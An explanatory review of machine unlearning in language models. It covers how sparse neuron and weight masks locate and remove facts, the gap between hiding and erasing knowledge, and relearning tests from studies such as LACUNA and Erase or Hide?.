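# Sparse masks for removing individual facts from language models

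## What it means to remove a fact from a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, and by learning to predict them it picks up much of their content, such as where a politician comes from, how a novel opens, or how a virus enters a cell. Researchers in machine unlearning try to remove some of that content without ruining the rest. One family of methods uses a sparse mask, a list of zeros and ones that picks out a small share of the model's internal parts. If a piece of knowledge is stored almost entirely in those parts, switching them off removes it.

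Copyright is one reason to remove a fact from a language model. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles, as Ren, Xing and colleagues recount in *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods. People may also want their personal data removed. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to erasure, though lawyers still dispute whether it applies to trained models, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). A third reason is to limit access to dangerous knowledge. Much of what helps in making a vaccine also helps in making a biological weapon, so Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues propose in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that developers offer such abilities only to users with a legitimate need.

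### Neurons, weights and training

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLPs hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, and researchers mostly look there for stored facts.

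An MLP is easiest to picture as a row of hidden neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The layer multiplies the incoming vector $x$ with the key, entry by entry, and sums the products; a negative sum becomes zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which measures how well the text so far matches the pattern in the key. The layer then scales each value vector by its neuron's activation and adds them all up:

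$$y = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero (newer models use smoother functions). The model's weights are the numbers inside the keys and values, and similar numbers elsewhere in the network. This interpretation of the MLP goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a paper on the neurons behind arithmetic, for example, still uses it.

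Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, sampled 160 neurons, and showed annotators the texts that activated each one most. The annotators found a recognisable pattern for every neuron. One responded to text about TV shows, another to phrases ending in a time range. But a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, which is hundreds at least, and in at least about 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction was a word that no single neuron ranked first. Many neurons normally combine to produce a prediction, and most of them also contribute to other predictions, so removing a fact is probably harder than finding one neuron and switching it off.

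Training makes this worse. The weights start out random. The model reads a batch of text and assigns a probability to each next token, and a number called the loss records how little probability it gave to the tokens that really came next. For every weight, calculus gives the gradient: how fast the loss changes when that weight moves a little. A gradient update then moves each weight $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss $L$, with a step size $\eta$:

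$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The process then repeats with the next batch, for many thousands of steps. It doesn't reserve any weight for a particular document. An article about a chemist and a page of recipes change the same weights. The final value of each weight is the sum of all these changes, so you can't recover the individual changes from it.

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) describes how training reinforces what many documents have in common from batch to batch. The model learns details peculiar to one document when that document comes up, loses some of them while training on other text, and learns them again at the next repetition. In ordinary training, this cycle runs through the whole network, so the traces can end up anywhere. The paper also proves that, in a simple two-layer linear network, gradient descent stores a memorised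 text by reusing the features that serve general language, even where separate features are available. Transformers are very different from linear networks, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the same happens in them, but it may help explain why ordinary text is so hard to remove from real models.

### A mask on eight neurons

Suppose a layer has only eight neurons and its output decides the next word directly. (In a real model, more layers usually come in between.) The prompt is "Ada Lind's birthplace is". Ada Lind is an invented person, and the right answer is Oslo. Four neurons are active, and each adds something to the score of two candidate words:

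| Neuron | What activates it | Adds to "Oslo" | Adds to "Lima" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the phrase "birthplace is" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | talk of places | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | the name Ada Lind | 3.0 | 0 |
| 8 | Scandinavian surnames | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 5, 7 | other things (inactive here) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 5.5 | 2.0 |

Language models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so if Oslo's score is 3.5 higher than Lima's, the model gives Oslo about 33 times the probability of Lima.

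Now take the sparse mask $s = (0,0,0,0,0,1,0,1)$, which selects neurons 6 and 8. Ablation means switching off, or setting to zero, whatever the mask selects. With $h_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, the layer's output becomes

$$y = \sum_i (1 - s_i)\, h_i\, v_i$$

Both words now score 2.0. The model still predicts a place name but favours neither word, which is roughly the desired result. If the mask had selected only neuron 6, Oslo would still lead by 0.5, or odds of roughly 1.6 to 1, and a trace of the fact would remain. But selecting neuron 8 also worsens predictions for every other Scandinavian surname, because that neuron contributes to them.

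Ablation can be temporary or permanent. Setting a neuron's activation to zero while the model runs leaves its weights in the file, so anyone who has the file can switch the neuron back on. Permanent ablation sets the neuron's weights in the file to zero. Some methods reverse the mask, using ones for the neurons that stay on, and remove a document's knowledge by never applying its mask.

### Facts, sources and capabilities

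"Knowledge" can mean a fact, a source, or a capability. These differ greatly in size, and a method that removes one may be useless for another. A fact is a single statement that the model can complete or give as an answer, such as that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. A source is the unit of training data that someone can ask to have removed, such as one Wikipedia article or the seven Harry Potter books. A capability is competence across a whole domain, such as virology. Roland and colleagues define a capability informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task.

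The largest method of this kind so far removes sources. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own mask in a single model with a billion weights. But their Wikipedia tests measure knowledge of facts, because checking whether an article's content is gone means asking about what the article states.

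Removing a source from a model removes a fact only if no other source supplies it. The founding year of the WHO appears in the article on the WHO, but very likely also in others on public health and the United Nations. If the WHO article is removed, the model should still answer 1948, because it learned the date elsewhere too. Ghosal and colleagues use the example of a newspaper investigation into a company's environmental violations. After a takedown, the model should no longer recall the names of whistleblowers that only this article printed, but it should keep what it learned about environmental regulation from other sources. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous fact has to find every source that states it or allows the model to infer it.

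A model can complete a text word for word even when exact copies of it have been removed from the training data. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected passages that the models could complete verbatim. They then filtered out the training text that shared short runs of tokens with those passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed a fraction of the passages verbatim. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar result for a one-billion-weight model after every exact copy of 1,000 memorised sequences was removed. Near-copies and predictable phrasing seem to be enough for a model to reproduce some texts.

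### The retrained model as the standard

What should a model look like after a successful removal? The usual answer is the retrained model: one that developers train from scratch on all the data except the target. Ren and colleagues put this as an optimisation problem. Let $p^*$ be the output probabilities of the retrained model, and $D$ some measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. Unlearning then looks for the reachable model whose outputs $p_u$ come closest:

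$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

A model fails the standard if it still recites the removed article or has become useless on every neighbouring topic. The standard is also better than the simpler one that the model should output nothing informative about the removed text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) treats the two as equivalent, and they nearly are for a fact with a single source. They differ for the founding year of the WHO, because a model that never saw the WHO article would still get the year right from other sources.

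Bogen and colleagues reasonably doubt that retraining should be called a "gold standard". Someone must first decide what belongs to the target, such as whether photographs of children in Halloween costumes count when the target is Spider-Man. A retrained model can also produce output that resembles the removed data, because it generalises from what remains. Two training runs on identical data give somewhat different models, so a small difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one need not mean much.

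The main obstacle to retraining is money, though. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models. That total covers several models, so it gives only a rough idea of what one retraining would cost. Deletion requests arrive one after another, and California's privacy law gives a business 45 calendar days to reply, or 90 with an extension. A developer could collect requests and retrain once for the whole batch, as Bogen and colleagues note, but would still have to retrain repeatedly. A research group can afford to retrain a model with a billion weights, so experiments at that size can include a retrained model for comparison.

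### Hiding and erasing

Most methods that need less compute are post-hoc, meaning they start from a model trained in the ordinary way. The simplest is gradient ascent, which flips the sign of the update so that the target text becomes less likely. The model eventually stops giving the right answer, but it may still contain the knowledge.

In the eight-neuron example, neuron 2 was inactive on the prompt about Ada Lind. Further training could teach it to respond to her name and add −3.5 to the score of "Oslo". Both words would then score 2.0, exactly as after the ablation, but neurons 6 and 8 would be unchanged. The model would still contain the fact, with neuron 2 suppressing it, so anything that disturbed neuron 2 would bring the fact back.

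Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found this pattern in models with three billion weights. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability, which shows whether the neuron raises or lowers that probability. If unlearning erased a fact, the upward effects should shrink. They did somewhat, but for most methods the downward effects grew by substantially more.

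Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of erasing. Imagine that the WHO dated from 1949 instead of 1948, and that the training data reflected this. If unlearning really erases the year, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. Formally, let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has erased the fact if and only if the mutual information is zero:

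$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested for it experimentally, using a form of relearning test. They took facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on 628 of the facts and asked it about 157 others. Training on the first group can't teach the model the second, so if it answers the second group more accurately than guessing would, the answers must still have been in the weights. On knowledge from the original training, the fine-tuning recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy from before unlearning, for every method they tried that had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

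Yang and colleagues found weaker but still worrying recovery of facts about celebrities. Gradient ascent cut one model's accuracy on these facts from 92 per cent to zero. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the removed facts brought accuracy on the others back to 68 per cent, and fine-tuning instead on 1,000 harmless instruction-following examples unrelated to the celebrities brought it back to 17 per cent. Someone customising an unlearned model could therefore restore removed content without meaning to.

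Relearning tests need care when one part of the removed material helps predict the rest. Any model fine-tuned on half a novel will get better at predicting the other half, because names and style carry over. The unlearned model should therefore be compared with a model retrained without the book. If it relearns no faster, little of the book can have remained in it. The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. Roland and colleagues use 512 text sequences and expect that, with much more data, even a model that never saw the removed domain would learn part of it. A test that recovers nothing is weaker evidence than one that recovers the removed material, because a better attack may exist.

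Ren and colleagues argue that a company running a commercial service may only need the model to stop reproducing certain content in normal use, so hiding a fact can be enough. Hiding it is not enough once the weights are public and anyone can fine-tune them.

To erase a fact, a developer needs to know which weights hold it. Tying knowledge to a known set of weights or neurons is called localisation. One way to do this is to search a trained model for the set that holds the fact. This works on existing models, but only if ordinary training produced such a set. Another way is to assign each source to a set of weights or neurons before training, which removes the need to search. The developer must then decide in advance what counts as a source and train the model from scratch.

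## Finding a fact in a model that is already trained

A trained model has far too many possible masks to test them all. A single layer of 4,096 neurons has $2^{4096}$ subsets, and a fact may depend on several layers at once. Testing neurons one at a time is feasible but can mislead, because other neurons can compensate for the one switched off. In the eight-neuron example, switching off only neuron 8 reduces Oslo's lead from 3.5 to 3.0, which might suggest that the neuron hardly matters.

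Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, learned the whole mask at once by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the model. They wrote facts as triplets, such as (house, is a, building), turned each triplet into a sentence, and checked how much probability the model gave to the last word of "A house is a building". Training the mask leaves the model's weights fixed and changes only one extra number per weight, which determines whether the mask selects that weight.

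### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Gradient descent works on quantities that can change a little at a time, but a mask entry is either zero or one. Bayazit and colleagues therefore gave each weight $i$ a real-valued score $l_i$ and turned it into a soft gate $g_i$ between zero and one:

$$g_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \epsilon_i}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon_i = \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}$$

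The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between zero and one. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between zero and one. At lower values of the temperature $\tau$, most gates lie closer to zero or one. The mask entry $s_i$ is 1 if $g_i$ exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The gate exceeds 0.5 exactly when the noise term falls below $l_i$. Because the noise follows a logistic distribution, this happens with probability $\sigma(l_i)$. A score of 0 selects the weight half the time, a score of 3 about 95 per cent of the time, and a score of −4 about 2 per cent. Training therefore samples many different masks while the scores are near zero, and the mask varies less from sample to sample as they move away from zero.

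Rounding the gate also leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow, because a step function is flat almost everywhere. The standard remedy is a straight-through estimator. The model runs with the rounded mask, but the gradient calculation uses the slope of $g_i$ instead of the step's slope.

The loss then determines which scores rise. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the probabilities that the model with weights $\theta$ gives for the missing word in text $x$. With the selected weights removed they become $f(x,(1-s)\odot\theta)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and is zero when they agree. For the target facts, the loss is

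$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, f(x,(1-s)\odot\theta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. For everything the model should keep, the comparison is with the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x,\theta) \,\|\, f(x,(1-s)\odot\theta)\big)$$

Bayazit and colleagues computed this term once on other facts of the same form and once on ordinary text from Wikipedia. A last term keeps the mask small. It averages $\sigma(l_i)$ over all weights, which is the share of weights that the mask can expect to select:

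$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_i \sigma(l_i)$$

The full loss adds the terms up, with weights $\lambda$ that the researcher sets:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}}^{\text{facts}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}}^{\text{text}} + \lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The suppression term goes further than the retrained-model standard requires. A model trained without the fact that a house is a building would still give nouns a higher probability than other words at the end of the sentence, but this term pushes the model towards giving every word the same probability.

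Bayazit and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, in four sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, and masked only the upper half of the layers. They used ten sets of related facts with 11 to 40 facts each, and learned one mask per set, so none of their masks isolates a single fact. They measured the effect in perplexity, which expresses how unsure a model is: at a perplexity of 100 it is about as unsure as if it had to pick among 100 equally likely words. For the smallest model, and averaged over the seven sets from the dictionary database WordNet, the changes were:

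| Removed | Share of maskable weights | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original perplexity) | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Learned weight mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned neuron mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight masks did what they were trained to do. They also worked on 20 phrasings not used to train them and in the larger models, where the rise in perplexity varied a lot (256, 5,780 and 536, in order of model size). The maintenance terms were essential. Without the one for other facts, perplexity on those facts rose by about 1,700, because the easiest way to suppress one set of facts is to suppress them all.

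Masks over whole neurons did worse, and they harmed other facts more than switching off random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that each neuron contributes to too many pieces of knowledge for such a mask to separate them.

Repeating the search with a different random seed produced a very different mask. Weight masks for the same facts had only 3 to 4 per cent of their combined weights in common. Removing only the weights that three such masks shared raised the perplexity of the target facts by 8, compared with 379 for a single mask. Removing every weight that appeared in at least one of the three raised it by 1,984, and raised perplexity on other facts by 45. So removing different sets of weights can disrupt the same facts, and a model with one set removed can still hold part of what the other masks would remove.

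Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. Researchers removed facts relevant to 363 questions in a common-sense quiz, then trained the model on the quiz's other questions. When training could change only a new output layer, the model scored 14 points lower on the 363 questions than an intact model trained the same way. When training could change more of the network, the gap was about 4 points. Some of the knowledge had probably survived or returned quickly.

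GPT-2 dates from 2019, and these experiments now matter mostly as the origin of the method.

### A separate mask for each kind of question

In June 2026, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) applied the method to models with up to 27 billion weights. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, they used it to check whether a model has a single record of each fact. You can ask for the capital of France directly, offer four cities to choose from, or ask whether it is true that Paris is the capital. A database would look up the same entry each time. If a language model does too, removing that entry should make all the answers wrong.

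They trained one mask for each pair of a fact and a task, where a task is a format such as an open question, a gap to fill or a multiple-choice question. Some tasks embed the fact in a chain, for example by asking for the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark. The masks select MLP neurons and attention heads, the separate units of a layer's attention part. A good mask has to meet three criteria:

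- **Necessity.** With the selected parts switched off, the probability of the right answer should fall to chance level $c$, which is 0 for an open question, 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for true or false. The loss is the squared difference, $(p_{\text{off}} - c)^2$.
- **Sufficiency.** A meaningless placeholder such as "xx" replaces "France" in the prompt, which leaves the model unable to answer. The selected parts then receive the activations they had on the intact prompt. If they carry the fact, the answer should come back, so the loss is $(p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}})^2$.
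- **Specificity.** Neither intervention should change the model's answers about the same fact in other tasks, or about other facts in the same task.

Together with a penalty on the number of selected parts, this gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

with $\beta = 10$ in the main experiments. Elhelo and colleagues trained such masks for 437 facts in total in three models (the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 and the 9B version of Gemma 2), and for 42 more in the 27B version of Gemma 2. The facts cover five relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument, and the models already answered them reliably in every task. The tests used new phrasings.

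For the official languages of countries in the 7B model, switching off a mask cut accuracy on its own fact-task pair by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8 per cent. Restoring the selected activations recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. In the 27B model, the cuts ranged from 10 to 93 per cent, with side effects of at most 2 per cent. A 10 per cent cut is weak, since the model still gives the right answer most of the time. True-or-false questions and questions about which option is wrong were the hardest to isolate.

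The masks for one fact had no parts in common, but Elhelo and colleagues had made this a requirement of the search. When they dropped the requirement, masks for different tasks still shared only about 5 per cent of their neurons (0.4 per cent would be expected by chance). However, the specificity term penalises any mask that includes parts other tasks rely on, so the search avoids shared parts even if they exist. The experiment therefore shows that each task depends on some parts of its own, but it can't show that the tasks have no parts in common.

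A second experiment without masks strengthens the case. Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages of OLMo 3 7B's training. If the model kept a single record of each fact, then whenever it could state a fact in one format, it should also have been able to state it in any other format it had generally learned to handle. It failed to do so in 48 per cent of the 1,031 cases they could check.

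If a developer tries to make a model unlearn a fact by finding it with fill-in-the-gap prompts and removing what the mask selects, the model may still be able to answer multiple-choice questions about it, and nobody can list every way of asking. Ablation also reduces accuracy less when the model reasons in writing before it answers. For the locations of landmarks in the 9B model, switching off a pair's own mask cut accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but only by 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned first. Many current models reason by default, so testing with direct questions alone probably overstates how much an ablation has removed.

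### Does the mask show where the fact is stored?

Switching off neurons can destroy an answer even if those neurons don't store the fact, because the answer also depends on neurons that only pass the fact along and neurons that recognise the type of question. To test a localisation method properly, you therefore need a fact whose location you already know.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created such facts themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known only in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older data. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of the value vectors, froze all other weights, and trained until the model had memorised the sentence. Then they ran five localisation methods and counted how many of the neurons they had trained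 each method found.

Nobody knows which neurons store a passage that a model memorised in its original training, as they do for artificial memories. Chang and colleagues therefore switched off the neurons each method picked and measured how much of the passage the model could still reproduce. This benchmark ranked the five methods in the same order as the one using artificial memories. The best was Hard Concrete, which learns near-binary gates much like those of Bayazit and colleagues. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, switching off the 0.5 per cent of neurons it selected made the model forget 57.7 per cent of a passage's tokens on average. But every method also damaged other memorised passages, because the neurons that matter for one passage also serve others.

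Does knowing the location at least help to change a fact? Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for causal tracing, a popular way to find the layers that hold a fact. A model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise on the tokens of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original vector $v$ at one layer, leaves the noise elsewhere, and records how much of the probability returns:

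$$\text{effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}, v) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely predicted how well facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could be edited at a given layer. They traced 652 facts and then used an editing method called ROME to overwrite each one with a false one at various layers. A large tracing effect suggests that the layer carries the fact, so edits should work best where the effect is large. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and the tracing result added 0.1 percentage points. Part of the reason is that ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer they tried except the last,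 which left little room for tracing to improve the results.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue convincingly that an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact because it overrides the old fact without deleting it. To recover the original answers, they trained a single mask over the edited layer on 3,000 ROME edits. Removing the 10 per cent of the layer's weights that this mask selects made GPT-2 XL prefer the original answer again for 82 per cent of edits not used in training. In newer models with 3 and 7 billion weights, the figures were 79 and 68 per cent. The edited layer seems to produce an unusually strong signal that later layers attend to too much. ROME can therefore change a fact even when nobody knows where the original is stored.

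The same question arises for unlearning. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first compared three localisation methods with a random choice of value vectors, and the random choice gave the better balance between forgetting and retention. The methods may simply have picked the wrong vectors, so the researchers next controlled where the knowledge was stored. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on questions about invented authors, then taught each model a second set of authors while allowing only a random tenth of the value vectors to change. What the model knew about the second set had to come from changes in that tenth. They then applied four unlearning methods, once to that tenth and once to a different random tenth.

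It made no detectable difference. Across both models and all four methods, every p-value was above 0.3, and in several comparisons the wrong tenth did slightly better.

This is less strange given that neuron 2 could hide Ada Lind's birthplace without any change to the neurons that held it. The scores that Lee and colleagues used depend on outputs, so hiding a fact counts as much as erasing it. Their result shows that changing almost any large set of weights can stop a model from stating a fact, but it is little evidence of whether the fact is still in the model.

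Two other papers suggest that location does matter for erasure. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish parts that strongly affect the output from the MLP layers that look up a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. Confining unlearning to the lookup layers made the removal hold across more question formats and resist relearning better. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, collected hundreds of value vectors that each encode one recognisable concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, while directly ablating them removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts.

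### LACUNA

The most thorough test so far places facts in known weights and tries to recover them after removal. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) wrote personal data about 1,200 invented people into chosen weights of two models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 per cent of the maskable weights, with no overlap. All weights are maskable except the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks.

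They then continued the models' training on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people (articles, posts, and questions and answers). Ordinary text could change every weight, but text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, because the training code set all other gradients to zero (a technique known as gradient routing). They settled on 5 per cent because, with masks of 1 or 2 per cent, neither model memorised the data well enough to be useful. Even in the smaller model, 5 per cent comes to tens of millions of weights for about 200 people, far more than a few neurons per fact.

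Three of the groups were targets for removal and three were to be kept. Boglioni and colleagues tested e-mail addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, using only profiles that the models had demonstrably memorised. They compared three existing methods. SimNPO fine-tunes the whole model to make the target answers unlikely. AlphaEdit, a successor of ROME, edits MLP layers that earlier tracing work identified. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. A fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the true location. It uses a simple combination of gradient ascent on the target data and ordinary training on the data to keep, and changes only weights in the three target masks.

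To measure precision, pick one weight at random from inside the target masks and one from outside. Precision is the probability that the inside weight has the higher score for how strongly the method changed it. A method that ignores location gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Boglioni and colleagues scored the changes in several ways, for example by size or by whether they reversed what training had written, and credited each method with its best result. These are the figures for e-mail addresses:

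| Method | Precision, 1B | Target tokens still correct, 1B | Precision, 7B | Target tokens still correct, 7B | Change in general knowledge score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

The existing methods do no better than chance, or barely better, including the two designed to find the right place first. Restricting the measurement to the modules those two had chosen to edit doesn't improve their precision. The other three kinds of data give nearly the same precision.

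The results would look better if judged by outputs alone. In the 7B model, MemFlex removed the target addresses as completely as OracleGrad did, and the model still gave all the answers it was meant to keep. In every test, those answers concerned a different kind of data from the target. But MemFlex cut their probability to almost zero, whereas OracleGrad left it at 99.9 per cent. SimNPO kept those answers intact but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data removed.

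Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the removed data. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on questions about other invented people, whose data it had also memorised, and counted how many of 100 target profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. As in the relearning test of Deeb and Roger, the fine-tuning data contained none of the removed answers. For e-mail addresses, much of the data came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, some after SimNPO, and least after OracleGrad. For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO prevented leaks as well as OracleGrad did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers at all in the 7B model. The larger model also leaked much less overall, perhaps only because the attack was too simple for it.

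This probably doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that the true location gave no advantage, because the two experiments measure different things. Lee and colleagues used the same algorithm on the right and wrong locations and compared the outputs. LACUNA also tests whether the fact can be recovered, which can distinguish hiding it from erasing it. But it doesn't run OracleGrad's algorithm on an equally large set of wrong weights, so some of OracleGrad's advantage could come from the algorithm rather than the location. Applying the resurfacing test to that control would settle much of the disagreement.

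Even if OracleGrad's success is due entirely to location, nobody can use it on an ordinary model. It works because Boglioni and colleagues put the data in a known place and kept a record of where. An ordinary model has no such record, and its data may not be confined to a particular place.

### What a search costs

Elhelo and colleagues give unusually clear figures for the compute needed to learn masks. Training all the masks for one fact took about ten hours on a high-end GPU, which could handle two facts at a time. That works out to five GPU-hours per fact, or about 2,200 for the 437 facts. At that rate, removing one fact from each of six million Wikipedia articles would take 30 million GPU-hours, or more than 3,000 years on one GPU. A smaller model would need less, and a developer could learn one mask for a batch of facts, as Bayazit and colleagues did. But each new deletion request would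 still require a new optimisation, a list of prompts that express the fact and a list of things to preserve.

The result may also go out of date if the model is fine-tuned. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and tracked which parts mattered for a task as training went on. The important parts shifted considerably, even for tasks the model had already mastered. The shift was largest in attention, while the MLPs stayed fairly stable, which is encouraging for masks that target facts. But the smallest unit they tracked was a whole weight matrix, so individual neurons within a stable MLP may still have changed roles.

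The resulting mask worked on the test prompts, but the model might still give the answer when asked another kind of question. Another seed might also have produced an almost entirely different mask. Relearning tests can reveal that a removal failed, but no search guarantees that the fact is gone.

Better search methods may help, but how a model stores its knowledge also limits what they can achieve. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models that kept different pieces of knowledge more separate lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to retain. The experiments in *Memorization Sinks* also support this finding. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine it to particular weights from the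 start.

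## Training a model so that one document's knowledge collects in known neurons

LACUNA controlled where data was stored by letting text about an invented person change only the weights assigned to that text. A less strict approach lets every document train most of the network, but also gives each one some extra neurons that few other documents use. Information specific to a document then tends to collect in its extra neurons. The idea comes from image classification, where it is easy to tell what a network has memorised.

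### Example-tied dropout

Suppose someone labels a training photo of a frog as "truck". Nothing in the other training photos suggests that answer, so a network that gives it must have memorised this photo. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10 per cent of the training images a random wrong label and looked for where the networks stored those labels.

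No single layer held the wrong labels that the network had memorised. The researchers reset one layer of a trained network to its random starting values and retrained it on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network gave nearly all the wrong labels again, so the other layers must have held enough information to restore them. Switching off about 5 well-chosen neurons was enough to change the network's answer for a mislabelled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. But the 5 neurons were scattered across the layers, and finding them took a separate search for each image.

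Maini and colleagues therefore fixed the neurons in advance. They adapted dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network can't depend on any of them. In example-tied dropout, the selection depends on the image. A fraction $p_{\text{gen}}$ of each layer's neurons stays on for every image. Each image also gets a fixed subset of the remaining neurons, a fraction $p_{\text{mem}}$, which is on only when that image comes up. After training, the researchers switched off all neurons except those that were always on.

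They tested this on small photos of objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and photos of house numbers (SVHN). Each cell gives the accuracy before and after they switched off the memorisation neurons. For mislabelled images, "accuracy" means giving the wrong label from the training data:

| Data set | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
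| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

All three data sets have ten classes, so random guessing would reproduce about 10 per cent of the wrong labels. The networks reproduce far fewer, presumably because they now classify the pictures correctly. They also do slightly better on new images. Switching off neurons during training doesn't have this effect by itself. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary dropout still learned 99.5 per cent of the wrong labels, and a sparse network learned 99.8 per cent.

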